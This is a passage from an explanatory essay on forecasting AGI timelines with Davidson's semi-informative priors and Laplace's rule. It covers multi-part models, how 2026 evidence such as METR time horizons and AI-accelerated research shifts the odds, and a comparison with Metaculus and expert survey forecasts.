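The commenter who rejected the idea of a first trial also objected to the assumption of a constant chance. The commenter wrote that under the model each failure leaves the field "in exactly the same state" as any other, and called this "obvious nonsense".

Another commenter replied with the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as light-bulb filaments. Carbonised cotton would have worked even if he had tried it first, and each new material had about the same chance as the last until he found one that worked. The first commenter thought this described only the last stage of a much longer process. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric lamp in centuries of trying. Humphry Davy made short-lived ones early in the nineteenth century, and dozens of working designs came before Edison's. A constant chance might suit Edison's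 few years of testing, but the count of failures for AGI covers the whole history of the field.

The history of the light bulb supports the objection, but we know when the chance of success rose only because we know when the bulb arrived. Someone in 1800 who expected the chance to rise steeply at some point would still have had to spread that rise over many possible decades.

### A description of belief

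Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic. He replies that starting the count later changes the forecast little. He also replies that the calculation doesn't need trials, because it can be treated as a curve showing how someone in 1956 might have spread their belief over the total time AGI would take. People can judge what the curve implies, such as the 25 per cent chance of AGI within a century under the 1/300 prior, without believing that p is constant.

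On this view, the false assumption matters only if a more realistic curve would give the coming years a very different probability. Davidson expects the difference to be less than a factor of two if the new curve reflects the same initial view of how hard AGI is and the same response to failure. The difference could be larger if the curve made AGI especially likely or unlikely in the years to 2036, but he thinks nobody in 1956 could have justified such a curve.

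He admits that this argument is not conclusive and lists eleven families of distributions that someone might still try. At least two of them add nothing new. The Yule–Simon distribution is what his own method produces with one virtual failure, so it includes Laplace's rule, and the Lomax distribution is the continuous form of his method. A better test is a model in which AGI has several parts.

### AGI in several parts

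Suppose that AGI requires k separate breakthroughs, and that progress on one reveals nothing about the others. Each breakthrough has one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/M. The chance that researchers achieve a given one within n years is n/(M − 1 + n), so the chance that they achieve all of them is

(n/(M − 1 + n))^k.

Davidson keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25 per cent to compare only the shapes of the curves. The first-trial probability for each part must therefore rise with the number of parts, from about 1/300 for one part to 1/100 for two and 1/16 for ten. The first four columns of figures below give the annual chance of AGI if it has not already arrived. The last column gives the chance from 2027 to the end of 2036.

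| Parts | First year | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 70 years | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.32% | 0.30% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.29% | 0.34% | 3.4% |
| 10 | about 0 | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.43% | 4.2% |

With several parts, the annual chance starts near zero and rises for decades before it slowly falls, which is much closer to the pattern expected under the objection. After 70 years, though, the estimates from all three models are within a factor of two of each other. The models with more parts give higher estimates because they assign less probability to the early years, leaving more of the 25 per cent for later in the century.

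The models give similar results because the observer learns only that AGI has not arrived, and so doesn't know how many parts remain. With two parts, after 70 years without AGI, there is a 58 per cent chance that only one part is missing and a 42 per cent chance that both are. The chance of finishing next year is 1/171 if one is missing and 1/171 squared, which is negligible, if both are. Nearly all of the annual chance therefore comes from the possibility that one part is left. Even with ten parts, there is still a 36 per cent chance that only one is left.

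Davidson also simulated a model in which researchers must complete the steps in order, at most one a year. The annual chance then stays low for longer. With ten steps, it overtakes the one-part model's annual chance after about 50 years, and from then on the two again agree within a factor of about two.

The agreement depends on keeping the 100-year chance at 25 per cent. Davidson describes a case where the models disagree, which combines a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 with a hundred parts and matches the models over 500 years instead. The one-part model then gives AGI a 0.9 per cent chance by the end of 2036, and the hundred-part model gives 0.08 per cent. Davidson thinks it reasonable to give this view some weight but not to be confident in it. So the reply works for people who in 1956 would have given AGI a fair chance within a century, but not for those who thought a century was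 far too short.

### When the number of missing parts is known

Suppose the observer concludes that current AI systems still lack particular parts. If researchers have tried and failed to complete each part for 70 years, and Laplace's rule applies to each separately, the chance that they complete a given part in the next ten years is 10/81. If the parts are independent, the chance that they complete both of two missing parts is (10/81)², and the chance that they complete all of three is (10/81)³. Davidson did the same calculation at the end of 2020, when the chance for one part was 16/81.

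| Missing parts | By end of 2036, seen from end of 2020 | By end of 2036, seen from end of 2026 | By end of 2100, seen from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 51% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.19% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.003% | 3.5% |

An observer may believe that AGI has three parts without knowing how many are missing. If Laplace's rule applies to each part, that observer is 98.6 per cent sure that only one is left, and gives AGI a 12.2 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2036, almost the same as under the ordinary rule. Learning that all three parts are missing cuts this chance by a factor of about 65, to 0.19 per cent. The agreement between the models therefore shouldn't reassure someone who knows anything about how far the field has come.

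The low figures depend heavily on the assumption that the parts are independent. Davidson points out that the figures would be the same if AGI had 1,000 parts and researchers had already completed 997, because success with those parts doesn't change the model's estimates for the last three. In practice, one advance often solves several problems. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a single breakthrough would supply all three missing parts, the forecast for 2036 rises from 0.19 to 2.6 per cent.

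They also assume that researchers have worked on every missing part since 1956. Davidson mentions that this work may have begun only recently, but doesn't calculate the effect. If researchers have tried for just five years, Laplace's rule gives each part a 10/16 chance of being completed in the next ten years, and three independent parts a 24 per cent chance of all being completed. That is about twice the forecast for AGI as a single goal with 70 failures. Listing the missing parts can therefore raise or lower the forecast, depending on how long researchers have seriously tried to complete each one.

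### What the rule leaves out

Judging which parts are missing requires looking at what AI systems can do, which Davidson's method deliberately excludes. It also excludes estimates of how far researchers have come towards AGI, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, AI researchers' forecasts, and theorems from computer science. He says the method is of little use when such evidence is reliable. For example, it would be a poor way to forecast the next iPhone's release date if Apple has already announced it, or the number of transistors on a chip while that number grows at a steady rate.

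In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out this evidence made his near-term figures too high. AI systems were far from matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and he didn't think they were improving fast enough to get there within a few years. But surveys of experts gave AGI a higher chance in the coming decades than he did, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra's draft report on the computation that advanced AI might need gave it a slightly higher one. Economic history was ambiguous. Income per person in the United States had grown steadily for 150 years, with no sign of the acceleration AGI might cause, but some models of the world economy over much longer periods predicted such an acceleration this century.

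His reason for lowering the near-term figures depended on how large the gap was and how slowly it was closing. Both have changed since.

### Evidence from 2026

One measure of the gap is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that a system can complete at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute was surveying AI experts at the time, and their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Nearly all the progress they expected over eight months came in under three weeks.

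AI now also speeds up AI research, which contradicts a constant chance more directly than any test score does. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) collects estimates of how much faster programmers work with AI. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put the figure at 4 times on average. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo settled on 2 times. Ryan Greenblatt estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole.

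A simple way to include this is to count a year of faster research as more than one trial. At 1.7 times the old speed, the next ten years contain 17 trials instead of 10. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 then rises from 12 to 19 per cent under Laplace's rule (17/88), and from 2.6 to 4.4 per cent with a first-trial probability of 1/300. If research as a whole ran at 4 times the old speed, the chances would be 36 and 9.8 per cent. These estimates are rough, because faster coding doesn't supply the computing power that experiments need.

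The effect would be far larger if the speed-up kept growing. Kokotajlo estimates that the amount by which it exceeds 1 doubles every five months. If the speed-up starts at 2 and coding is treated as the whole of research, five years of such growth would contain almost 2,500 trials. The chance of AGI within those years would be 97 per cent under Laplace's rule and 87 per cent with 1/300. After five years, coding would be about 4,000 times as fast as without AI. Few people would extend the trend that far without question, but the forecast now depends almost entirely on how long the trend lasts and hardly at all on the 70 failures.

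Both kinds of evidence raise the near-term chance of AGI, whereas Davidson expected evidence about current systems to lower it. The size of the increase is harder to estimate.

### Combining the prior with evidence

The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For AGI by the end of 2036,

new odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if AGI arrives by then ÷ probability of the evidence if it doesn't).

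The ratio in brackets measures how strongly the evidence favours early arrival. A ratio of 7.1 would make Laplace's prior odds of 10 to 71 even. The table gives the ratios that would move each prior to three forecasts.

| Prior | Chance by end of 2036 | Ratio for 25% | Ratio for 50% | Ratio for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 12% | 2.4 | 7 | 21 |
| Jeffreys | 6.4% | 4.8 | 15 | 44 |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 2.6% | 12 | 37 | 111 |

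Suppose someone thinks that the progress of the past few years had a 50 per cent chance of happening if AGI arrives by the end of 2036, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. The ratio of these two probabilities is 5, and the three forecasts become 41, 26 and 12 per cent. With a ratio of 100, they would be 93, 87 and 73 per cent. Strong evidence brings the forecasts closer together, but the choice of prior still matters a great deal at ratios of around 5 or 10.

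High test scores don't always give a large ratio, because people who expect AGI late may also expect rapid progress on tests. The scores are then nearly as probable on their view as on the other. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey in which people had predicted that year's results. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One year of test results therefore did little to settle the disagreement, much of which is about whether better scores and faster AI research will lead to systems that can do the rest of people's work.

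A forecaster can multiply the ratios for different pieces of good news only if the pieces are independent once we know whether AGI arrives in time. Longer time horizons and faster coding both reflect the same improvement in models, so multiplying their ratios counts much of that improvement twice. Expert forecasts raise the same problem, because the experts have seen these results too.

### Current forecasts

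Since January 2020, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, have estimated when the first general AI system will appear. In mid-2026 their median was November 2030, with a 25 per cent chance by March 2028 and a 75 per cent chance by October 2036. The estimate has moved quickly. In late October 2025 the median was still June 2033, with a 75 per cent chance by June 2045.

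According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was once 50 years away. To reach a 75 per cent chance by the end of 2036, someone who starts from Laplace's rule would have to multiply the odds by about 21, and someone who starts from 1/300 would have to multiply them by about 111.

To count as AGI in the Metaculus question, according to Longterm Wiki, a single system must pass a Turing test (convince people in conversation that it is human), show robotic abilities, and score highly on two sets of test questions, one on general knowledge and one on programming. The robotics requirement makes this definition stricter than Davidson's, which covers only cognitive tasks. It is easier to meet in other respects, because a system could pass all the tests and still be unable to replace human workers.

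The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 expect AGI much later. In that survey, AGI means a commercially available system that can outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is easier to meet than Davidson's on both performance and cost. But the question was whether most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and they could agree some time after it first exists.

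The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, assuming it does happen, a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying the last three figures by 80 per cent gives rough overall chances to compare with the priors.

| By end of | Median expert | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
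| 2039 | 20% | 15% | 3.4% |
| 2050 | 40% | 25% | 6.1% |
| 2065 | 60% | 35% | 9.6% |
| 2100 | 80% | 51% | 17% |

The experts' odds of AGI by 2039 are only 1.4 times those from Laplace's rule, or 7 times those from 1/300. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, gave the same 80 per cent and a slightly earlier median of 2047. The Metaculus odds of AGI by 2039 are at least 3 to 1, while the experts' are 1 to 4. The two groups could see much the same evidence, yet their odds differ by a factor of at least twelve, probably in part because they define AGI differently.

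An earlier survey of AI researchers, conducted by AI Impacts in 2023, shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. Some questions asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two descriptions are close to equivalent, yet the researchers gave the first a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. At the end of 2023, Laplace's rule gave a median date of 2091, between the two survey dates.
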